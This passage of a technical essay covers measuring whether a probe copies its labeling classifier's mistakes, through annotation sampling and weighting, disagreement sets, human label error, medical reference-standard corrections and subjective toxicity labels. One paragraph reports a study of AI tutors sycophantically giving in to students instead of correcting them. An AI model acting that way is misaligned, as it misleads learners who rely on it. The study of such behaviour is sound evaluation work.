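Coin flips in place of the re-labeling would have raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on QAGS-C by about 5.3 points. The re-labeling raised it by less, so the design alone could have produced the whole gain. Coin flips would have added only 3.6 points to Gemini's accuracy, so almost five points of its gain need another explanation. On SummEval, coin flips would account for 23 of GPT-5 mini's 38 extra matches and 40 of Gemini's 72.

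The accuracy gains that Atasoy and colleagues estimate for all of SummEval, 2.3 and 3.8 points, can't be right. They put GPT-5 mini's new accuracy at 91.0% and Gemini's at 90.7%, but also estimate that both models match the human label on 92.4% of summaries. Neither model's accuracy can be lower than the share of summaries on which both match the label. The counts in the table come directly from the 100 decisions and are consistent with one another.

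The two researchers matched the models' answers more often than coin flips would have, which shows that they preferred those answers. The models may have found errors that the original annotators missed. But the researchers saw the models' reasons and quotations while deciding, which Atasoy and colleagues accept can influence a decision. When the two still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote that included both models settled the label. Annotators who had seen only the article and the summary would have provided better evidence.

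The new accuracies also assume that every unanimous label is correct. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose to 96.2%, but its true accuracy would be about 92% if the original annotators and both models were all wrong about 5% of the 194 unanimous summaries.

### Which savings are sound?

A developer can safely make some items more likely than others to be selected for human annotation, provided that every item in the pool has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The developer weights each annotated item by the inverse of its chance, so an item with a 10% chance counts as ten items and one with a 2% chance counts as fifty. To estimate b, the developer adds up the weights of the labeler's mistakes that the probe repeated and divides by the total weight of all the labeler's mistakes found. The shortcut breaks the selection rule because items on which the probe and the labeler agree have no chance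 of selection.

| Items that humans annotate | What the labels can estimate | What they can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Labeler error rate, b and concept accuracy | Behavior on rare kinds of mistake, unless the sample is very large |
| Only those where probe and labeler differ | Which of the two makes fewer mistakes | Labeler error rate, b or concept accuracy |
| Sample based on the labeler's score, with weights | Everything a random sample can | Behavior on confident mistakes, unless the sample includes enough of them |
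| Only those where several labelers disagree | Which labeler or probe is better on those items | Labeler error rate, or b for mistakes that the labelers share |
| All differences between probe and labeler, plus a random sample of agreements | Everything a random sample can | The type of shared mistake, if the sample contains only a few |

### Sampling by the labeler's score

A labeling classifier that gives a score usually makes more mistakes near its threshold, so annotators can find mistakes faster there. Suppose a toxicity classifier has scored 100,000 comments. It is wrong on 30% of the 10,000 closest to the threshold and on 2% of the other 90,000, for a total of 4,800 mistakes. If annotators label 1,000 comments from the first group and 2,500 from the second, they will find about 350 mistakes, 300 in the first group and 50 in the second. A random sample of 3,500 comments would contain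 about 168.

These 350 mistakes are not a representative sample of the 4,800. If the probe repeats 40% of the mistakes near the threshold and 80% of the others, a simple count puts b at 46%. Weighting each mistake in the first group by 10 and each in the second by 36 gives the correct estimate, 55%. Welbl and colleagues reweighted their toxicity ratings for the same reason.

Sampling by score saves about a third of the annotation work in this example, which is less than you would expect from the number of mistakes. A random sample of 350 mistakes would give a margin of about ±5 points, but here the margin is about ±6 because 50 comments represent more than a third of all the mistakes. The random sample of 3,500 comments would have had a margin of about ±7.5, and it would have needed about 5,400 comments to reach ±6.

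The second group is worth annotating, even though skipping it would save more work, because a classifier can be confidently wrong, as Detoxify is about the "stupid essay". A probe can easily learn such mistakes. A sample taken only from near the threshold would never include them, and weights can't make up for items that had no chance of selection.

Some published methods deliberately give certain items no chance of being annotated. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) selects prompts from a stream for people to annotate, in order to find the best of many language models. The method weights each annotation by the inverse of its selection probability and needs up to 72% fewer annotations than competing methods. It never selects a prompt when all the models give the same answer. This doesn't affect the ranking, because a shared wrong answer lowers every model's score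 equally. But excluding these prompts would ruin an estimate of b, which depends on shared wrong answers.

### Disagreement among several labelers

Another way to find likely mistakes is to run several classifiers on a large unlabeled pool and have people review the items on which the classifiers disagree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, used this approach to compare image classifiers and called it the maximum discrepancy competition. They collected 168,000 photographs from Flickr and ran 11 classifiers on them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they picked 30 photographs on which both were confident but their answers differed most in meaning. Five graduate students then judged the answers.

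The students labeled 1,650 photographs, less than 1% of the pool, and a larger pool would not have required more labels. In 53.5% of cases, exactly one of the two classifiers was right. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the usual ranking by accuracy, and it also separated two classifiers whose accuracies on the standard test differed by only 0.05 points.

Wang and colleagues stress that the contest compares classifiers but can't measure how accurate any of them is. They also report that those same two classifiers gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of 7,500 especially difficult photographs. A contest between the two would not select any of those 3,149 photographs.

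A developer can also use this approach to compare two probes, such as one trained on the labeler's labels and one trained on human labels. In the earlier example, the two probes repeat 96% and 4% of the labeler's 500 mistakes. If they also err on the same correctly labeled items, and the first probe repeats every labeler mistake that the second repeats, they differ on 460 of the 10,000 items, all of them labeler mistakes that only the first probe repeats. Annotators would find the second probe right on all 460, which accounts for the whole 4.6-point gap in accuracy.

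For truth labels, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) used disagreement between detectors to build *FaithBench*, a benchmark of hallucinations in summaries. They ran five automatic detectors on summaries by ten language models and kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labeled the summaries, with two or three people to each. The final benchmark has 660 summaries.

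All the detectors that Bao and colleagues tested did little better than chance. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on faithful summaries) of 58%. The selection explains part of this, because two detectors that give opposite answers always average 50% accuracy on those cases. But it can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4-Turbo was not one of the five detectors used to choose the articles and still scored only 57.7%.

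A set chosen this way reflects the detectors available at the time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the same benchmark for a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini. Bao and colleagues also warn that results on their benchmark may not hold for summaries in general. They found a clear and unwelcome hallucination in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries, but this isn't an estimate of how often GPT-4o hallucinates in general.

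The method has a similar bias when the aim is to estimate b. Suppose a labeler has made 500 mistakes on 10,000 items, and a second labeler gives a different label on 800 items, including 350 of the mistakes. Annotating those 800 finds as many mistakes as annotating 7,000 at random. But both labelers make the other 150 mistakes. If both are language models, some of these may be common misconceptions, which the probed model could share. If the probe repeats half of the 350 and 90% of the 150, its true b is 62%, but the 800 annotated items would give an estimate of 50%.

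The second labeler should therefore be as different from the first as possible. Detoxify would be a poor check on Perspective, because it was trained on data from Jigsaw, which built Perspective. The developer should also draw a random sample from the 9,200 items on which the labelers agree, and weight it to reflect those items' share of the full dataset.

Disputed items can also help researchers write the instructions before the main annotation begins. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using an early set of instructions. Experts then labeled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasoning, and a language model used this to revise the instructions. Language models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time with the revised instructions, and 57.8% with instructions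 that experts had refined over six months. For a toxicity or truth probe, labeling a few dozen disputed items could reveal early on that the instructions don't cover cases such as quoted insults or partly true answers.

### Auditing a random sample of the agreements

The shortcut becomes sound if annotators also check some of the items on which the probe and the labeler agree. In the earlier example, the 390 differences include 200 labeler mistakes that the probe did not repeat. The missing number is the 300 shared mistakes among the 9,610 agreements. If annotators check a random 1,000 of these agreements, they will find about 31 mistakes. Scaling up gives roughly 300, with a margin of about 100 either way, so

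b = 300 / (300 + 200) = 60%

with a range of about 50% to 67%. The developer has paid for 1,390 annotations. The same number spent on a plain random sample would have given a margin of about ±11 points instead of ±8, and reaching ±8 would have taken about 2,300.

An existing estimate of the labeler's error rate, e, usually can't replace the audit, because most validation samples are too small. The 200 unrepeated mistakes are 2% of all items, so b = 1 − 0.02/e, which is 60% if e is 5%. But if that 5% came from annotators finding ten mistakes in a random sample of 200, e could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%, and b from about 20% to 80%.

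If annotators check n randomly chosen agreements and find no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of shared mistakes is below 3/n. For 300 agreements, the limit is 1%. In this example, 1% of the 9,610 agreements would be 96 shared mistakes. The probe did not repeat another 200 of the labeler's mistakes, so b could be as high as 96/296, or 32%. Finding no mistakes in 300 agreements would therefore rule out a probe that copies most of its labeler's mistakes, but not one that copies a quarter of them.

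The developer can make the audit more precise by sampling more of the agreements that look doubtful. Suppose a second labeler disputes 600 of the 9,610 agreements, including 200 of the 300 shared mistakes. If annotators check 300 of those 600 and 700 of the other 9,010, the margin on b falls from about ±8 points to ±6 with the same total of 1,000 checks. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 shared mistakes that the second labeler also missed, because annotators will find only about eight of them.

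## What if the human annotators are wrong or disagree with each other?

Each text in a disagreement set has one wrong label. Sometimes that label is the human's, although the calculations so far have assumed it is always the classifier's. When the human label is wrong, a probe that labels the text correctly agrees with the classifier, so the test counts the probe's correct answer as a repeated classifier mistake.

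### How much do human mistakes distort the test?

Let h now stand for the share of human reference labels that are wrong (not for activations), and let e be the labeler's error rate, as before. If humans and the labeler make mistakes independently, the labeler alone is wrong on e(1 − h) of the texts and the humans alone are wrong on h(1 − e). The share of apparent labeler mistakes that are really human mistakes is then

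π = h(1 − e) / [h(1 − e) + e(1 − h)]

A human error rate of 5% lowers a perfect probe's measured accuracy by five points on an ordinary test set, but can lower it by fifty points on a disagreement set. The table assumes that the labeling classifier is wrong on 5% of texts.

| Human error rate h | Human mistakes in the disagreement set, π | Perfect probe's measured accuracy, all texts | Perfect probe's measured accuracy, disagreement set |
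|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 99% | 84% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% | 90% | 32% |

A more accurate labeler makes the problem worse. If e is 1% and h is 5%, human mistakes make up 84% of the set.

Where only the humans are wrong, the labeler is right, and the probe matches it at the rate a. So

observed error agreement = (1 − π)b + πa

With e and h both at 5%, a probe that is always correct has an observed error agreement of 50%, the same as a probe that guesses on the disputed texts. An exact copy of the labeler still has 100%. Human mistakes can therefore make a good probe look more like an imitator, but they don't lower the error agreement of a probe that copies the labeler.

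Solving for b gives a correction:

b = (observed error agreement − πa) / (1 − π)

The developer can estimate a from the texts where the labeler and the humans agree, because if each errs independently 5% of the time, both are wrong on fewer than 0.3% of those texts. If a is 96% and the observed error agreement is 70%, the corrected b is 44%. Dividing by 1 − π also doubles the margin of error, from ±4.5 to about ±9 points with 400 disputed texts.

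Uncertainty about h is a bigger problem. The developer sees only how often the two labels differ, which is 9.5% of texts in this example, and many combinations of e and h produce that rate. If h is 3%, then e is 6.9% and the corrected b is 59%. If h is 7%, then e is 2.9% and the corrected b is 5%. A rough impression that the annotators are "about 95% accurate" is therefore not enough to correct b.

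Agreement between annotators gives a better estimate of their error rate. If two people each err independently at rate h, they disagree on 2h(1 − h) of texts, so a 10% disagreement rate implies an h of 5.3%. This estimate is optimistic because the errors may not be independent, and shared mistakes don't produce disagreement.

### What do re-checks of disputed texts find?

A developer can measure π directly by asking other people to judge the disputed texts. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) did this for four datasets in which people had labeled whether one text was factually consistent with another. It relabeled 160 examples from each with an ensemble of four language models, including GPT-4. Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the ensemble and the original label differed, without seeing either label, and discussed the cases where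 they disagreed with each other.

| Collection | Disputed examples | Original human label wrong | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 62% |

In one BEGIN example, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled as inconsistent with it. When the ensemble disagreed with a human label with more than 95% confidence, the human label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. Human labels therefore most need rechecking where the labeling classifier disagrees with them most confidently.

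The same people can also be much more reliable on one question than on another. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared human and language-model labels on 60 workplace tasks. Reviewers examined 20 disputes about which permissions an AI agent needed and judged the human wrong in ten, the model in eight and neither in two. In 24 disputes about how sensitive the task's data was, they sided with the model in only six. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that a developer shouldn't reuse an estimate of π from another labeling task.

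Annotators can also make systematic mistakes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) examined 91 cases in which most annotators and most language models disagreed about whether a conversation showed harmful intent. Annotators often filed a conversation under one category when several applied. They also flagged alarming wording that the written rules exempted, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. On those texts, a probe that correctly ignored such wording would appear to track its labeling classifier instead of the intended concept.

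Re-checking can remove human mistakes from the disagreement set as well as measure π. If half of the disputed texts are human mistakes and the re-checkers are wrong on 1% of the disputed texts, only 1% of the remaining "labeler mistakes" will be human ones. But disputed texts are harder than average, and if the re-checkers are wrong on 20% of them, a fifth of the remaining set will still be human mistakes. Mixing in some undisputed texts keeps the re-checkers from assuming that every case is contentious.

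### What if humans and the labeler make the same mistakes?

Re-checking only the texts where the humans and the labeler disagree misses texts that both got wrong. If each errs independently on 5% of texts, both are wrong on only 25 texts in 10,000, out of the labeler's 500 mistakes. But their errors are unlikely to be independent when the labeler learned from human votes, as Perspective and Detoxify did. If crowd workers tend to overlook veiled hostility, a classifier trained on their votes will probably overlook it too, and new annotators from the same crowd will agree with the classifier.

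Suppose the labeler and the humans are each wrong on 5% of texts, and both are wrong on the same 3%. They then disagree on only 4% of texts, and those disagreements include two fifths of the labeler's mistakes. If the probe repeats 90% of the shared mistakes and 40% of the labeler's other mistakes, its true b is 70%, but even a flawless re-check of the disagreements gives 40%. A developer who knew that h was 5% and assumed independence would use the 4% disagreement rate to calculate a labeler error rate of −1.1%. Because that value is impossible, the developer could tell that the assumption had failed, but a milder correlation could bias the estimate without making it impossible.

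Automatic judges sometimes make the same mistakes. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two language-model judges checked whether AI tutors had given in to students instead of correcting them. The researchers reviewed a random 100 cases on which the judges agreed and overturned ten. Both judges had passed the tutor in all ten. With a sample of 100, the true share of agreed verdicts that reviewers would overturn could be from about 5% to 18%.

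The correction also assumes that the probe is as accurate on the texts humans got wrong as it is elsewhere. If people make mistakes mostly on hard texts, the probe may match the labeler's correct answer on only 80% of them instead of 96%. In the earlier example, this would raise the corrected b from 44% to 60%.

### Do the corrections used in medicine help?

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test against a reference that makes mistakes. A formula by Staquet and co-authors corrects for this when the reference's own accuracy is known. For a toxicity probe, it estimates sensitivity (the share of toxic texts that the probe flags) as

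(Fs − f) / (T − N(1 − s))

Here N is the number of texts, T the number that humans call toxic, F the number that the probe flags, and f the number that the probe flags but humans call harmless. The humans' specificity, s, is the share of truly harmless texts that they call harmless.

The formula becomes unstable when few texts are toxic. If humans call 80 of 1,000 comments toxic, the denominator is 30 when s is 95%, 10 when s is 93%, and −10 when s is 91%. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, found the same problem in simulations. The formula was accurate at moderate rates of disease, but below 10% or above 90% it could give sensitivities outside the range from 0 to 1. Yue's annotators called 7.6% of news comments toxic, which is below the 10% threshold.

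An alternative formula by Brenner usually gave estimates that were too low. For one cancer-screening test, the uncorrected sensitivity was 65%, while Brenner's formula gave 50% and Staquet's gave 89%. Both formulas failed when the test and the reference tended to make the same mistakes.

Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, also allow for experts who interpret the same result differently, and estimate their reliability from how often they agree. They applied this method to recordings of brain activity that specialists had read without knowing anything about the patient. The estimated specificity ranged from 64% to 81%, depending on how accurate they assumed the reference reading was. Like the simpler formulas, their method requires independent errors.

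Latent class models don't need a known error rate, because they treat the correct answer as a hidden variable and estimate the accuracy of the probe, the labeler and the human label from the pattern of results. But three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible patterns, which supply seven independent numbers. The prevalence of toxicity and the sensitivity and specificity of all three already make seven unknowns. That leaves too little data to also estimate whether the probe and the labeler share mistakes, which is the purpose of the test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same shortage of data for three medical tests, and deals with it by assuming, among other things, that the reference never gives a false positive. According to an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection from a 2016 conference, different assumptions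 about shared mistakes can produce inconsistent accuracy estimates.

More annotators would supply more patterns, provided their mistakes are independent. Another option is to combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. *Of gastro and the gold standard*, a study of norovirus tests, counted a specimen as positive if electron microscopy was positive or if two other tests were both positive. Because the rule applies to every specimen, it avoids the bias of re-testing only the disputed ones. A developer could combine annotators the same way, but should leave the labeler out of the rule, since including it would hide some of its mistakes.

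### When is a disagreement not a mistake?

All of these corrections assume that each text has one correct label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* distinguishes this case from one where annotators' standards differ. When there is a single correct answer, a wrong label can come from a difficult text, a lasting trait of the annotator, such as a lack of medical knowledge, or a momentary lapse. When standards differ, each annotator also has a personal correct answer. One person may consistently find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another consistently doesn't, without either making a mistake.

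To tell which case applies, annotators can judge whether each other's labels are valid. If most of the variation comes from certain texts that confuse everyone, a single correct answer is plausible. If it comes from certain annotators, or from pairs who regularly accept each other's labels but reject other people's, they probably have different standards. Most tasks probably involve both. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) also stresses that error and legitimate variation can occur in the same data.

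Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, separate the two by asking people the same question twice. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. If someone departs from it with probability p, two answers from that person differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The observed rate of self-contradiction, r, therefore gives

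p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Jigsaw's toxicity data includes about 100,000 repeated judgments, in which an annotator labeled the same comment twice. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p, the chance that a label differs from the annotator's primary label, is about 18%. If a share q of annotators called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (q − p)/(1 − 2p). A 60% to 40% split becomes about 65% to 35%. Correcting for self-contradiction hardly changes the split, so most of the disagreement is a stable difference of opinion.

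Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer. Its AUROC is 1 against the majority labels but 0.73 against individual primary labels. A real toxicity model's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The same adjustment left the imaginary classifier's accuracy at 99.7% when the task was to tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word.

The 0.73 estimate is quite uncertain. A method that didn't use the repeated judgments gave 0.81. A classifier that ranked comments by how many people object to them would also do better than one that gives only yes-or-no answers, but no classifier can agree with everyone on a comment that readers disagree about.

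These disagreements partly follow annotators' backgrounds. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged Civil Comments, the source of Detoxify's training data, to be more toxic than other raters did. Expertise doesn't necessarily produce agreement. Researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, compared with 0.48 for Welbl and colleagues' annotators.

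The most thorough data come from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which most users were trying to provoke the chatbot. They removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 judgments of each conversation. In-house safety experts also labeled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority of raters did in the other 4%.

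A gap this large and one-sided is unlikely to come from lapses, because taking the majority view of 104 people cancels most of them out. The experts also write the guidelines for raters and presumably apply a stricter standard. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences from rater error or poor task design.

Most projects have far fewer raters. If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five will reach the opposite majority 32% of the time. This falls to 15% with 25 raters and about 2% with 104. So a small panel can put a comment in the disagreement set by chance, even if no annotator makes a mistake.

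### Can a model predict which texts will divide people?

Developers could reserve extra annotators for contested texts if software could identify them. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained classifiers on majority labels from three collections of offensive or hateful posts. The less the annotators had agreed on a post, the less confident the classifier was in the majority label, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45. People often look for this kind of low confidence to find bad labels, but Anand and colleagues argue that it also picks out posts that are contested rather than mislabeled.

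Their measure requires the majority label, so it can't help choose which texts to annotate. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) used only the classifier's uncertainty about new texts. This uncertainty's correlation with annotator disagreement was at most about 0.2 for emotions and film reviews, and generally much lower for hate speech.

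Asking a language model how annotators would vote isn't reliable either. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with verifiable answers. On texts that strongly divided annotators, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. Telling the chat models to think step by step helped. Training on questions with a single right answer may make a model worse at recognizing questions that don't have one.

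### What about factual questions?

Annotators can also disagree about facts, but a stable difference of opinion does not make both answers true. Deconvolution would be unsuitable for a truth probe, because an annotator's firmly held misconception would count as that person's correct answer.

Extra annotators don't help if most of them lack the relevant knowledge. If 60% of the available annotators share a misconception, a majority vote of five will be wrong 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single annotator. Truth labels therefore need to come from people who know the subject or look up the answer.

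Other disputes come from the question annotators are asked. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression". An annotator who knows of no such study may answer "unverifiable" one day and "false" the next. With only two labels, annotators have to guess, and a labeler that guesses differently will appear to be wrong. Obeso and colleagues' labeler counted "insufficient information" as "hallucinated", but another developer could reasonably exclude such claims.

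An adjudicator can settle many of these cases by checking sources. Each annotator records the passage that supports their label, and the adjudicator reads the passages without knowing which answer the labeler gave. The guidelines should define adequate evidence and allow the answer "cannot be determined". The developer then leaves texts with that answer out of b and reports how many there were.

### What do the remedies cost?

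| Remedy | What it improves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More raters per text | Lapses and chance majorities | Shared misconceptions remain |
| Expert adjudication | Missing knowledge and misread rules | Experts may not judge as readers do |
| Keeping only consensus texts | Confidence in each label | Contested texts disappear |
| Soft labels | Information about divided votes | Needs many raters, and gives no simple count of mistakes |
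| Separate results by rater group | Shows whose judgment the probe matches | Multiplies the annotation and widens the margins |

Adding raters greatly reduces the effect of mistakes that annotators make independently. If each annotator is wrong on 10% of texts and the labeling classifier on 5%, human mistakes make up 68% of the disagreement set with one annotator, 35% with a majority of three and 14% with a majority of five. At the 20 seconds per comment and €16 an hour assumed earlier, 20 more ratings on each of 400 disputed comments would cost about €700.

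The rule for combining the votes matters as much as their number. Nahum and colleagues tried both a majority vote and a strict rule, in which a single "inconsistent" vote decided the label. A strict rule suits a developer who must catch every case, but it produces more false alarms with each added annotator. If five annotators each wrongly and independently flag 5% of harmless comments, a rule that needs only one vote will flag about 23% of those comments, while a majority vote will flag about 0.1%.

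Expert adjudication costs more per text, but only the disputed texts need it. If two adjudicators spend 15 minutes on each of 400 factual disputes at the students' wage, adjudication would cost €3,200, compared with about €22,700 for finding the disputes. Experts would charge more than students, and for toxicity they may apply a different standard, as the DICES experts illustrate.

Keeping only unanimous texts takes little effort and removes most human mistakes, but it also removes the cases the test is for. Gordon and colleagues cite a collection of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of annotators labeled 5% as hate speech, but all of them agreed on only 1.3%. Requiring unanimity would discard about three quarters of the tweets the majority labeled hateful. Suppose a probe repeats 70% of the labeler's 300 mistakes on divided texts and 30% of its 100 mistakes on unanimous ones. Its b would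 be 60% overall but 30% on the unanimous texts alone, so it is better to report both figures.

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, so the developer can weight a disputed text by how much the probe's answer matters to readers. If 95% of people call a comment toxic, a probe that repeats the classifier's "harmless" label agrees with 90 percentage points fewer people than one that answers "toxic". If 60% call it toxic, the difference is 20 points. Soft labels don't remove the need for a decision, though, since a moderation system must eventually keep or delete a comment, as Gordon and colleagues point out.

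Reporting results separately for each group requires enough raters in each one. Even DICES has only 13 to 25 people in each racial or ethnic category. Using five raters from each of four groups would raise the earlier toxicity budget from €3,800 to about €15,000. The set of texts where the classifier and humans disagree also depends on which group's majority label is used, so a difference in b between groups may reflect different texts as well as different judgments.

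### Does toxicity have a single correct label?

Berlin and Swanda regard a disagreement between competent readers as a gap in the definition, which can be closed by writing the rules in enough detail. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, and they extend it whenever language models from different companies disagree about a case. They also separate intent from content. A request for a defamatory message shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses, so an annotator who labels the request and a labeler that labels the reply could disagree without either being wrong.

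Short definitions leave much open to interpretation. When GPT-5.4 labeled the same conversations for nonviolent crime under different definitions, its labels differed on 21% to 59% of conversations, depending on which two definitions were compared. Under the detailed rules, three language models disagreed on 8% of conversations, and three human annotators disagreed on 30%. For harassment, which is closer to toxicity, the models disagreed only slightly less often than the humans, at 3.8% against 4.3%.

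Berlin and Swanda conclude that language models should produce the reference labels, because people can't keep such long rules in mind. That is risky when the probe's labeler is also a language model. Even if the reference labels are consistent, they could share mistakes with the labeler's, and those mistakes would not appear in the set of examples where the two disagree.

Other researchers object to trying to minimize disagreement. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls doing so and "fixing" datasets a gross oversimplification, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the text or the context. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) argue that a majority vote implicitly overrides minority groups' judgments, and that developers should state whose judgments they want a classifier to follow. They propose that developers do this by choosing the composition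 of a "jury". But someone still has to choose the jury, and treating every vote as a viewpoint would also preserve careless votes.

Concept accuracy means something different under each position. If written rules define toxicity, concept accuracy is the share of texts on which the probe gives the answer the rules require. A perfect probe scores 100%, and annotators who misapply the rules are wrong. If toxicity depends on readers' judgments, concept accuracy is the share of a chosen population that agrees with the probe's answer, averaged over texts. A probe can score at most 60% on a comment that divides people 60 to 40, so even the best possible probe scores below 100% overall.

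The rule-based meaning suits a probe that enforces a company's policy. The reader-based meaning suits one that predicts how people will react, and the usual definition of a toxic comment, as one likely to make someone leave a discussion, is about reactions. The choice can change the result substantially. On the DICES conversations, a labeler that always matched the experts would make no mistakes if their policy defined safety, but it would be wrong on 34% of the conversations if the raters' majority defined it. A probe that reproduced the labeler's labels would repeat those mistakes.
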